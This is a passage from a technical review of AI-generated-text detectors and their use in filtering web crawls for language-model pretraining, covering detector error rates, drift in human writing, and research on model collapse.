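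Other tests show losses of varying size. Xia and colleagues found that detectors trained on Qwen or Solar text did poorly on Llama's, while transfer between other models was more stable. Drayson and colleagues' detector lost less, with its AUROC falling from 0.986 to 0.943 on unfamiliar domains and text from GPT-4. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports accuracy on three models that its detector had not trained on: 92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69% for GPT-5. If half the test texts were human, the reported false positive rate of 0.66% implies that the detector caught about 85%, 80% and 38% of the AI texts, respectively. Adding GPT-5 text to the training data only partly solved the problem.

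These failures don't mean that the newest AI text has become indistinguishable from human writing. Ren and colleagues found that, with suitable training examples, a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly even on single sentences. There is a limit, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

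balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of human and AI texts that a detector classifies correctly. If the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text fell to 0.4, no detector could exceed 70% balanced accuracy.

### How quickly retraining catches up

A detector may miss much of a new model's text until the detector is updated. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 34% of scientific abstracts from GPT-5.4 as AI-written or AI-assisted. Detection improved considerably with version 3.3.2 in May. At the time of the first test, Pangram had reported 99.5% sensitivity to GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their choice of prompt and data could explain the difference.

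In June, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 500-word passages from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors missed at most 1% of passages written from a plain request, but 10% to 18% when Epoch AI gave the model five passages by a particular author and told it to imitate the style. The detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of imitations.

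*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a false negative rate of 0.34%, a false positive rate of 0.0041%, and better generalisation to unfamiliar text than Pangram 3. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the new model is six times larger than Pangram 3 and misses one-sixth as many AI texts. These figures are averages over the company's own benchmarks, so they can hide a failure on one new model or genre. *SnapJudge* (2026) found such a failure in mathematical papers, where Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed.

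| Source | Pangram version | AI text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-5.4, scientific abstracts | 34% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Three models, plain requests | 100% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | The same models, imitating an author | 90% |
| *SnapJudge* | 4 | GPT-6 Astra, mathematical proofs | 11% |
| He and Govindan | Not stated | New Wix builder, blog posts | 100% |
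| *Frontier models need only one text* | 4.1 | Fully AI-generated documents | 97% |

The worst results come from scientific and mathematical text. Most web pages more closely resemble Wix blog posts than proofs, so detectors may do better on them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) supports this reading. Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 of its test texts from recent models, which included news articles, encyclopedia pages and Reddit posts. But those texts also included research abstracts, so genre can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. A well-maintained commercial detector probably catches most web prose that current models write from plain prompts, with temporary gaps after major model releases.

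Retraining a classifier on a small amount of text from new models can narrow such a gap. *SnapJudge*'s own detector caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs before it was trained on any text from the new models and 65% afterwards. An update can also introduce new mistakes. Pangram reported that version 3.3 was better at recognising long AI-generated documents but slightly more likely to flag human text run through Google Translate. Developers therefore have to measure error rates again after each update, and could keep the unfiltered pages to rescore them later.

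Ren and colleagues propose a way to adapt classifiers without waiting for labelled examples. Their method takes a set of known human texts and a large batch of unlabelled texts, and trains a classifier to label all the known texts human and as few of the others human as possible. Text from the same new model tends to be similar, so the classifier can learn to recognise it without labels. In tests on unfamiliar models, the method worked about as well as training on labelled text from the right model, and sometimes better.

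A developer with a web crawl has plenty of unlabelled text for this method. But if the known human texts are old, the classifier might learn to recognise new subjects instead of text from new models. Pages from 2026 mention people, products and events that pages from 2021 don't, so the classifier could label recent human pages as AI text. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a web crawl.

### The AI text that stays in the corpus

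A filter changes the composition of the AI text it leaves behind. If *s*<sub>new</sub> and *s*<sub>old</sub> are its sensitivities to text from newer and older models, then

new-to-old ratio after filtering = ratio before × (1 − *s*<sub>new</sub>) / (1 − *s*<sub>old</sub>)

Suppose a corpus contains 150 pages written by older models and 150 by newer ones, and a detector catches 90% of the older models' pages but only 30% of the newer models'. Filtering leaves 15 pages from the older models and 105 from the newer ones, so the newer models' share of the AI text rises from half to 88%. As newer models write more of the web, an ageing detector leaves more AI text in the corpus, and more of that text is the kind it often misses.

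Running the same detector over the filtered corpus won't reveal this loss of accuracy, because every remaining page has already scored below its threshold. A developer would need to check a sample with a newer version of the detector or a different kind of detector.

The missed pages can also contaminate the training data for later detectors. If the other 700 pages are human and the false positive rate is 4.5%, the filter keeps about 668 of them, so AI text makes up 15% of what remains. A developer who used these pages as examples of recent human writing would train the next detector to classify newer models' text as human.

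### Changes in human writing

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. They counted 17 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots. Eleven more than doubled in frequency between 2021–2022 and 2024, while five ordinary connecting words stayed flat or declined.

The rise did not always last. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. By 2026, only six of the 17 words were still used at more than double their earlier rate. Authors may have learned to avoid "delve", or newer models may use it less. In either case, a detector that relied on the word would soon have lost a useful cue.

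Some of the change in CHI papers began too early for chatbots to have caused it. The share of long words started to climb around 2021, but the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT widely. But the recent change is unusually large. A simple classifier using only function words, such as "of" and "across", could distinguish 2021–2023 papers from 2024–2026 papers with an AUROC of 0.864. The same test around 2014 gave 0.581, not far above guessing.

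On the wider web, Bestvater and colleagues counted four features that are common in AI text, using pages published after ChatGPT's release.

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The size of the increase depends on the starting point. Use of the listed words more than doubled from early 2023 but rose only 21% from late 2023. Use of em dashes nearly doubled from early 2023 and rose by a factor of 2.7 from late 2023.

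These counts mix human and AI pages, so they can't show whether people have changed how they write. If *p* is the AI share of the words,

overall rate = *p* × AI rate + (1 − *p*) × human rate

Pew flagged about 35% of the dated pages published since ChatGPT. If the AI share *p* is 0.35 and people still use 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words, AI text would need about 21 to produce the overall rate of 11.2. But if AI text uses only 12, people must now use almost 11. Both explanations fit the overall rate, and classifying the pages first doesn't show which is right, because a detector that responds to features like em dashes would tend to flag text by people who have adopted them.

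Unscripted speech is better evidence because a chatbot can't edit it. Yakura and colleagues, whose work Kosch and colleagues summarise, found that words associated with chatbots also became more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. They used a synthetic control, which estimates how a trend would have continued without an event, based on other series that closely followed the trend before the event. They concluded that ChatGPT's release had caused the rise. This supports the idea that people imitate chatbots, though speakers may sometimes repeat phrases from notes that a chatbot helped write.

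Kosch and colleagues did not follow the same authors over time. Doing so would rule out turnover among authors as the cause, but it would not reveal undisclosed AI use. To detect that, researchers need to observe the writing process, as the AITDNA team did. They could also randomly assign participants to read either AI or human text, then compare what the two groups write without a chatbot.

### Why old text can't show today's false positive rate

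A control crawl shows how often a detector flags human pages from before 2022. It contains no human writing about later events, no newer site templates and no writing by people who have picked up phrases from chatbots. Many benchmarks have the same limitation. For example, all 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test predate 2022. AITDNA is an exception, with 95 recent texts that people wrote without AI help. But the sample is so small that even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

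Ren and colleagues estimated the effect of ordinary change in human writing by treating 2010 as the last year of reliably human text. They trained a small classifier on sentences from that year's scientific abstracts and tested it on later ones. Its false positive rate rose from 14.1% on text from 2010 to 26.6% on text from 2020. A widely used method that estimates the AI share of a collection from word frequencies gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, though the real share was close to zero in both years.

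The rates for single sentences don't apply directly to whole web pages, and a stronger detector may be less affected. When the team estimated AI use in abstracts from 2025, its supervised classifiers, trained on text from 2020, showed an increase more than three times as large as its adaptive method did. Pangram 3.3.2's estimate was close to the adaptive method's. For this test, the adaptive method's labelled examples were known AI text instead of known human text. That version's false positive rate stayed near 10% from 2010 to 2020, but it was worse at catching AI text.

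If a classifier's error rates change without the developer's knowledge, this looks like a change in the amount of AI text. The table uses the same 1,000 English-only pages from August 2026, of which 328 are AI text. The developer assumes a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 4.5% throughout.

| Actual error rates | Pages flagged | Prevalence the developer calculates |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 266 | 33% |
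| False positive rate doubles to 9% | 297 | 37% |
| Sensitivity falls to 50% | 194 | 22% |
| Both change | 224 | 27% |

In the second row, the filter removes 60 human pages instead of 30, and the developer would attribute the extra flags to an increase in AI text.

Visokay and colleagues allow for this by letting each detector's error rates shift once after the control crawls. A prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, limits the size of the shift. A shift of one standard deviation would take a false positive rate of 4.5% down to 2.8% or up to 7.2%, and a sensitivity of 72% down to 67% or up to 77%. They chose a tighter prior for sensitivity because they can't distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in prevalence in the data after 2021.

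A single shift is a simplification, since sensitivity can fall with each major model release and recover when a company retrains its detector. Open Pangram doesn't change unless its developer publishes new weights. If its sensitivity has been falling since 2022, the estimated growth of AI text would tend to be too low, while a rising false positive rate would tend to make it too high. The adjustment makes the estimate of prevalence more cautious, but it doesn't identify which recent human pages a filter would wrongly remove. To measure the false positive rate on recent pages directly, researchers would need a large set of them that they know people wrote. Ren and colleagues expect such text to be expensive, and note that text people are paid to write would differ from ordinary human text.

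### Using only text from before 2022

A developer can avoid these problems without a detector by using only crawls from before 2022. Those crawls still contain spam, machine translation and a little output from early language models, so a date cut-off doesn't guarantee quality or purely human authorship.

The cut-off should use the date when the crawler saved the page, because publication dates are less reliable. In one analysis, He and Govindan discarded 2.5% of pages because their extracted dates were clearly unreliable.

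The main drawback of a cut-off date is that it discards later human writing. At the error rates in the earlier examples, Open Pangram would wrongly remove about 9% of the human pages in the August 2026 crawl, most of them bilingual. Excluding the crawl would remove every human page in it, although older crawls still hold some of the same pages. Among the dated pages that Pew found had appeared since ChatGPT's release, its detector left nearly two unflagged for every one it flagged, and a cut-off would discard both kinds.

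In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, filtering and sources of the training data. Models did worse when their pretraining data and the test data came from different periods. Fine-tuning did not make up the difference, so developers can't count on it to update a model pretrained on old text.

That experiment predates most of the AI text now on the web, so it shows harm from old data but doesn't compare it with the harm from AI text in new data. No study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on pre-2022 crawls, unfiltered recent crawls and filtered recent crawls. Such a comparison would need to test knowledge from before and after the cut-off separately, because a single average could hide a large loss on recent subjects.

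A developer could filter old and recent crawls differently. Unfiltered old crawls could supply most of the text, and recent pages that pass a current detector could supply newer knowledge. University and government sites are a good place to start because they contain so little AI text, but they would not replace recent product reviews, forum discussions and local news.

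## Model collapse and tests of filtering against it

Many experiments have produced model collapse, usually by training models entirely or almost entirely on the output of earlier models. A web crawl also contains a lot of human writing, so it matters how collapse works and how much human text is needed to prevent it.

### How rare events disappear

Imagine a model that learns only how often each thing appears in its training text, then writes new text with the same frequencies. It trains on 1,000 sentences about heating. In human writing on the subject, each of several obsolete valves comes up once per 1,000 sentences. The chance that a particular valve is missing from the training set is

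0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

The model's output will never include a valve missing from its training set, so a successor trained only on that output can't learn about it. The next sample may also leave out some of the valves that were in the first. The table shows the expected share of these valves missing from each training set under three ways of choosing the data.

| Training set | Only the latest model's text | Half the latest model's text, half new human text | All text so far |
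|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (all human) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2nd | 53% | 41% | 37% |
| 3rd | 63% | 42% | 37% |
| 5th | 73% | 42% | 37% |
| 10th | 84% | 42% | 37% |

In the middle column, new human text can restore a lost valve, so the losses soon level off. In the last column, the first human sentences stay in the training set permanently, so nothing in them can disappear.

Averages can hide this kind of loss. In the first column, the average valve still appears once per 1,000 sentences in the tenth set, because the few valves that remain appear about six times each.

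Real models have other errors besides this sampling error. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two: a network may be unable to represent the true distribution of text, and training may not find the best approximation the network can represent.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and published a version in *Nature* in 2024. They described an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare events, and a late stage, in which it blends distinct kinds of data and no longer resembles the original distribution. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model, on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later version on the output of the one before it.

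Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examine that experiment in a position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. The later models were damaged, but they did not keep getting worse. Their perplexity on human text rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They also wrote text that the first model would never have produced.

The experiment also replaced the training data in each round, as in the first column of the table. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) instead added each model's output to the existing data and found that collapse did not occur.

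A simple calculation shows why adding data helps. Suppose each model estimates one average from *n* values, then generates *n* new values around its estimate. Each batch adds a sampling error with variance σ²/*n*. If every model trains only on the latest batch, these errors add up, and after *T* rounds

variance = *T* × σ²/*n*

If every model trains on all the data so far, the batch added in round *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the total, so its error has 1/*t* of the effect:

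variance = σ²/*n* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*T*²) < 1.65 × σ²/*n*

After ten rounds, the variance is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. The variance in the second case stays bounded even though the human share of the data shrinks towards zero.

Developers who train on web data are closer to the second case, since old crawls remain available, but they rarely train on everything. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using data across generations of models. Schaeffer and colleagues consider one of these perhaps the most realistic, in which data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of them. Test loss, a measure of prediction error, appeared to stabilise in this case too, though nobody had yet proved that it must.

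### When a small share of AI text is enough

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its mathematical models, synthetic data still does some harm however large the training set grows, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the harm unless their weight also shrinks towards zero.

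This is because more data reduces random error but not a consistent difference between two sources. Suppose 30% of human recipes and 10% of AI-written ones give quantities in ounces. If a third of the recipes are AI text, a model will learn a rate of about 23%, however many recipes it sees. If a filter cuts the AI share to 12.5%, as Open Pangram would on recent English-only pages in the earlier example, the learned rate rises to 27.5%, which closes most of the gap with the human rate.

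Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models generally degrade more once the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. Their theory covers simplified models, such as regression, rather than full language models. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) confirms that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data leaves a permanent error, but finds that a two-stage training procedure avoids it. To apply that procedure to web text, a developer would presumably still need a classifier to separate synthetic text from real text.

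This result is compatible with the previous one. Accumulating data stops errors from growing without limit, but a model trained on mixed data can still be worse than one trained on the same kind of data without the synthetic part, which is the comparison *Strong Model Collapse* makes.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Under some definitions, any increase in error on real data counts as collapse, while others require error that grows without limit. Other definitions are based on vanishing variety, the loss of rare data, the appearance of invented data, or a smaller benefit from adding more data.

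Different definitions of model collapse can lead to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment on generated images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, which the researchers who ran it called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

How soon collapse occurs also depends on its definition. In a model like the valve example, total collapse means that only one item is left. The expected number of rounds before that happens is proportional to the number of training examples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare items can disappear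 much sooner, as in the valve example, where more than a third of the valves disappeared in the first sample.

Schaeffer and coauthors expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error if real and synthetic data keep accumulating, but they expect models to lose an unknown amount of rare data. Schaeffer is also an author of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so this forecast is not independent of the work on accumulation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also treats the term as unsettled and proposes another definition, based on the probability that a single chain of models ends up far from the truth. The average over many chains matters less in practice because a developer can afford to train only one.

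For a developer choosing a filter, the most relevant definition of model collapse is the loss of rare data, which is also the kind of loss an average score is least likely to reveal.

### Replay and the limits of cleaning

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, and reveals examples of it one at a time. A generator answers each example with a string. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings are valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary can also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without labelling them.

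Whether replay makes the game harder depends on how strong a guarantee the generator has to give.

| What the generator must achieve | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a fixed number of examples, whatever the language | None, and it needs no more examples |
| Succeed after a number of examples that depends on the language | Can make success impossible, even if the possible languages can be listed one by one |
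| Succeed eventually, on a complete sequence of examples | None if the languages can be listed; can make success impossible otherwise |
| Eventually name a whole language with no invalid strings | Can make success impossible, even with finitely many languages |

One defence, similar to data cleaning, is for the generator to ignore every example that matches one of its earlier outputs. This can fail in two ways. First, the adversary might show the generator almost nothing except its own outputs, so the generator learns nothing new. Racca and colleagues solve this for the first row of the table by restricting what the generator produces at the start. Second, the adversary can withhold a valid string until the generator has produced it, so ignoring that string discards real evidence about the language.

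An AI-text filter makes the second mistake when it removes a human page that reads like a model's output. But the comparison is loose, because the generator in the game can recognise its own outputs exactly, while a classifier has to guess whether a page came from any of many different models. The theory also covers only what is possible in the long run, so it can't predict how much accuracy a real model would lose.

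### Pretraining on mixtures

The experiments closest to real pretraining mix human web pages with text researchers generated deliberately. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to make two kinds of synthetic data from English Common Crawl text. The model made rephrased text by rewriting existing pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and textbook text by writing new chapters from keywords or outlines.

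The table compares models trained on these data with models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl text. It shows how well they predicted other English text from 15 sources, including Wikipedia.

| Training data | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased text | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast with large amounts of data |
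| Textbook text only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbook text | Worse |
| One-third textbook text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The last two rows are for models with 1 billion parameters. In a finer search, the best share of synthetic data was always below half. It was around 30% for rephrased text and often under 5% for textbook text in small training runs.

In these results, synthetic data did not always harm a model. The harm from textbook text fits the predictions of collapse theory, though, and a high share of synthetic data hurt larger models more than smaller ones. Kang and colleagues also found that the synthetic data had a slightly narrower vocabulary. Common Crawl resembled the test texts more closely than the mixtures did, but models trained on the mixtures often performed better, so similarity to human text doesn't fully predict how useful training data is.

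Part of the advantage probably comes from the weak baseline. Rephrasing an unfiltered page can turn clumsy or cluttered text into readable prose, which is a kind of quality filtering. A developer who already filters for quality might gain less from rephrasing.

Other pretraining experiments also show that human text is still needed. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixing in original web text beat training on synthetic text alone for every prompt it tested. Even rephrased low-quality pages gave competitive results when the rest of the mix was good. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that performance fell as the proportion of synthetic data in pretraining rose. The synthetic text in that study overused certain word sequences.

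As an alternative, Zhu and colleagues replaced only some tokens in human-written text and proved that this keeps test error below a fixed limit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by at least a fixed proportion in each round, but in practice the number fell only slightly.

Rephrased pages resemble human drafts rewritten by a chatbot, and textbook chapters resemble fully generated articles. If the comparison holds, a filter that removes only fully generated pages would discard the more harmful kind of AI text and keep the more useful kind. Nobody has tested this on AI text found on the web, which comes from many models and prompts. All of these experiments also cover a single round of training, so they can't show what happens when the next generation of models trains on the previous generation's output.

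### Weighting documents by a detector's score

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran the most direct test of an AI-text classifier as a defence against model collapse. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, they fine-tuned small language models over ten generations, with and without using a detector to select the training data. The published version covers GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and three sizes of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion.

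The human text came from WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "good" or "featured". The team split it into passages of 512 tokens. To make AI text, they gave a model the first half of each passage and had it generate a new second half. They trained each generation from the original pretrained model to predict only the second halves.

They first trained each generation entirely on the previous one's output to see how the method of choosing tokens affects collapse. The table gives perplexity on human test articles for the model trained on human text and for its successor nine generations later.

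| How the model chose each token | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 29.3 → 82.7 | 13.4 → 90.2 |
| Beam search, which looks for a likely sequence | 29.3 → 78.1 | 13.4 → 88.9 |
| At random, by probability | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |
| At random, favouring likely tokens slightly more | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| At random from the 50 most likely tokens | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 |

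The first two methods did far more damage than the others. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which people rarely use for open-ended writing, so their experiment probably overstates how fast collapse would happen with ordinary chatbot text. SmolLM2 hardly got worse when it sampled from its full distribution, even with no human text in later rounds.

#### The detector and the weights

For the main test, the team mixed human and AI passages and hid their origin. They trained a detector based on ModernBERT, a network with 150 million parameters, on a benchmark called MAGE, which has text from 27 language models. The detector gives each passage *i* a probability *q* of being AI text. The chance of drawing that passage for training is

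*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = (1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup> / Σ (1 − *q*<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>

where the sum covers all passages in the pool. A higher *b* favours passages with low scores more strongly. The team added it because 71% of the detector's training texts were AI-written, which made it too quick to label text as AI.

Suppose a pool holds four passages, two by people and two by models.

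| Passage | *q* | Weight if *b* = 1 | Weight if *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, informal | 0.20 | 55% | 99.9% |
| Human, formal | 0.60 | 28% | 0.1% |
| AI, edited by a person | 0.80 | 14% | 0.0001% |
| AI, unedited | 0.95 | 3% | almost 0 |

The formal human passage has half the weight of the informal one when *b* = 1, and (0.4/0.8)<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024 of the weight when *b* = 10. The best value of *b* in the team's validation tests was 10 for the three smaller models and 1 for the largest. At *b* = 10, the method can nearly remove human passages with middling scores.

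The team then drew 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contained, allowing repeats. To stop a few passages from dominating, they capped the copies of each at 10 for the two smallest models, 5 for the next and 3 for the largest. With a cap of 10, at least 15% of the pool's passages must appear in the training set.

#### Results

The next table shows how much lower perplexity was in the last generation with weighting than with training on the whole pool.

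| Model and choice of tokens | Half AI text | Two-thirds AI text, from the latest model | Two-thirds AI text, from all earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 most likely | 4.5% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-2, full distribution | 25.7% | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| SmolLM2 360M, 50 most likely | 3.1% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| SmolLM2 360M, favouring likely tokens | 2.2% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| SmolLM2 135M, 50 most likely | 4.2% | not tested | not tested |
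| SmolLM2 1.7B, 50 most likely | 0.9% | not tested | not tested |

Weighting lowered perplexity in every case. When GPT-2 sampled from the 50 most likely tokens and was trained on text from all earlier models, perplexity rose from 29.2 to 31.3 without weighting but only from 29.3 to 29.5 with it. The 25.7% figure looks like an outlier, because in every other pair of runs the benefit was smaller when the pool contained less AI text, and in this pair the share of tokens predicted correctly rose by only about 1%.

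The benefit also shrank with model size, from 4.2% for the smallest SmolLM2 to 0.9% for the largest. Larger models may write text that does less harm, or the detector may be worse at recognising their text. Three sizes are too few to predict the benefit for a model hundreds of times larger.

Drayson and colleagues also compared weighting with a perfect filter that removed every AI passage. When human and AI passages were equally common, weighting did better than the perfect filter. They conclude that some synthetic text is useful if a developer selects the right samples. Weighting may also have done better because it gave the models more training. In an evenly mixed pool, it draws three times as many passages as a perfect filter leaves. Some of the difference could therefore come from repetition, unless the models trained on the perfectly filtered data also saw their passages several times.

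Accumulating unweighted text from all earlier models made little difference to collapse in Drayson and colleagues' experiments. This result differs from Gerstgrasser and colleagues', probably because Drayson and colleagues kept the training set at a fixed size instead of letting it grow.

#### How far the results apply to web crawls

The experiment shows that a detector can reduce damage from AI text even when the amount of AI text in the pool is unknown. But like most collapse experiments on language models, it used fine-tuning. Every generation started again from models that had already learned English from a large pretraining corpus. A model pretrained from scratch on a mixed crawl lacks this protection, though it also trains on far more human text.

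The source text, WikiText-2, was unusually clean. It has one language, one genre and one standard of editing, and none of the shop templates, short pages or bilingual text that cause problems in web data. The detector therefore had few opportunities to penalise a particular group of human-written pages.

Even under these conditions, the first version of the detector classified only 60% of passages correctly when SmolLM2 sampled from the 50 most likely tokens, and 40% when its sampling slightly favoured likely tokens. Drayson and colleagues therefore retrained the detector with added text from a second benchmark, RAID, before using it with SmolLM2. A developer who doesn't know which models generated the AI text in a crawl can't check for such a failure so easily.

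### Selecting by quality or correctness

A developer can select passages by whether they are useful or true rather than by who wrote them. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues studied selection among purely synthetic samples. According to Drayson and colleagues, keeping the samples with high perplexity gave results similar to training on the original human data. A simple detector also treats high perplexity as a sign of human writing, so this method keeps the AI text that such a detector is most likely to label human.

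Checking for correctness can lower the error rate among the remaining pages even when detecting AI text does not. Suppose 10 of 100 AI-written pages contain a serious error. A detector that flags 72% of both accurate and inaccurate pages leaves 28 pages, of which about 10% still have errors. A fact-checking program that rejects 80% of the wrong pages and 5% of the correct ones leaves about 88 pages, of which 2.3% have errors. It would also remove inaccurate human-written pages, which an AI-text classifier is not designed to detect.

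Such a program is easier to build for code and mathematics than for travel guides, because a computer can run tests and check proofs. It also does little for variety, since a thousand accurate articles with the same structure and examples would all pass.

Some machine-generated text is so bad that AI-text classifiers may miss it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found a page in the FineWeb corpus from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. A simple statistical program had generated the text, which included phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The study estimates that FineWeb's pipeline retains 3.0% of such pages and recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Binoculars would probably pass this page too, since it gives random text higher scores than human writing.

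Selecting for quality has stronger support from pretraining experiments, though the benefit depends on the amount of training. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of several sizes, built like Google's Gemma 3, on 172 billion tokens. Filtered data gave significantly better results than a random sample on eight common tests. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that an unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than every filtered version it tested, and that this happened earlier in larger models.

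None of these pretraining studies compared selection by origin with selection by quality or correctness on the same recent crawl.

### Whether newer crawls train worse models

If AI text on the web were already very harmful, models trained on recent crawls should do worse than models trained on old ones. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's 2024 online report on the corpus, offers a rough check. For each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the team applied basic filtering and deduplication, then trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on different samples of 27 billion tokens. They averaged three late checkpoints from each run and compared the crawls' scores on standard tests.

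Some crawls gave much worse results than others, and the team found no conclusive explanation. The latest crawls gave good results. To check whether AI text might be involved, they counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these terms was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

Hugging Face concludes that the added AI text did not seem to harm the models drastically and may even have helped. The evidence can rule out a large effect at this scale, but not a small one. Crawls differ in the sites they cover as well as in their share of AI text, and the word count can't distinguish AI text from writing by people who have adopted its phrases. The newest crawl dates from 2024, when AI text was less common than it is now. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so a model's output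 could have become less varied without lowering its scores. Hugging Face also cautions that much larger training runs might give a different result.

A better test would compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of a recent crawl, a comparison that is still missing. It should also include a model trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered version, to separate the effect of removing AI text from the effect of training on less data.

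### Whether a filter can thin the tails it protects

Model collapse removes rare facts and styles first. An AI-text filter could also remove them if it misclassifies the human-written pages that contain them as AI text. The following is an inference from the valve example, because no experiment has tested it on a training corpus.

Assume a detector catches all AI text but also wrongly removes some human pages. The developer replaces everything it removes with more human text, so the training set stays the same size. If the filter removes all kinds of human pages at the same rate, 37% of the rare valves will be missing. Without the filter, the share missing settles at 42% when half the training set is AI text. The filter's advantage shrinks, and can reverse, if it wrongly removes pages about rare valves more often than other human pages. The table shows how much higher the removal rate for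 a rare subject can be than the rate for other human text before the filter does more harm than good.

| AI share of the training text | Break-even loss if models mention rare things as often as their training data do | Break-even loss if models never mention them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 33% | 5.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |

Real models probably fall between these extremes. The values in the middle column are low because AI text that faithfully repeats rare facts from the model's training data helps preserve them, so removing that text brings little benefit. A model that samples only from its most likely tokens is closer to the last column.

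Open Pangram's error rates on the control crawl were 28.5% for bilingual pages and 4.5% for English-only ones. At those rates, a subject that appears mainly on bilingual pages would lose about 25% of its weight relative to English-only human text (0.715 / 0.955 = 0.75). If a third of the unfiltered training text were AI-written, that loss would be well above the break-even point in the middle column and somewhat below the one in the last column. The filter could therefore help or harm such subjects, depending on how well models preserve rare information.

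The outcome is worse if the developer has no spare human text. In the valve example with half AI text, even a detector that makes no mistakes leaves only 500 human sentences, and 61% of the rare valves are missing from them. More crawling also won't recover a page about a rare valve if its site's template always triggers the detector.

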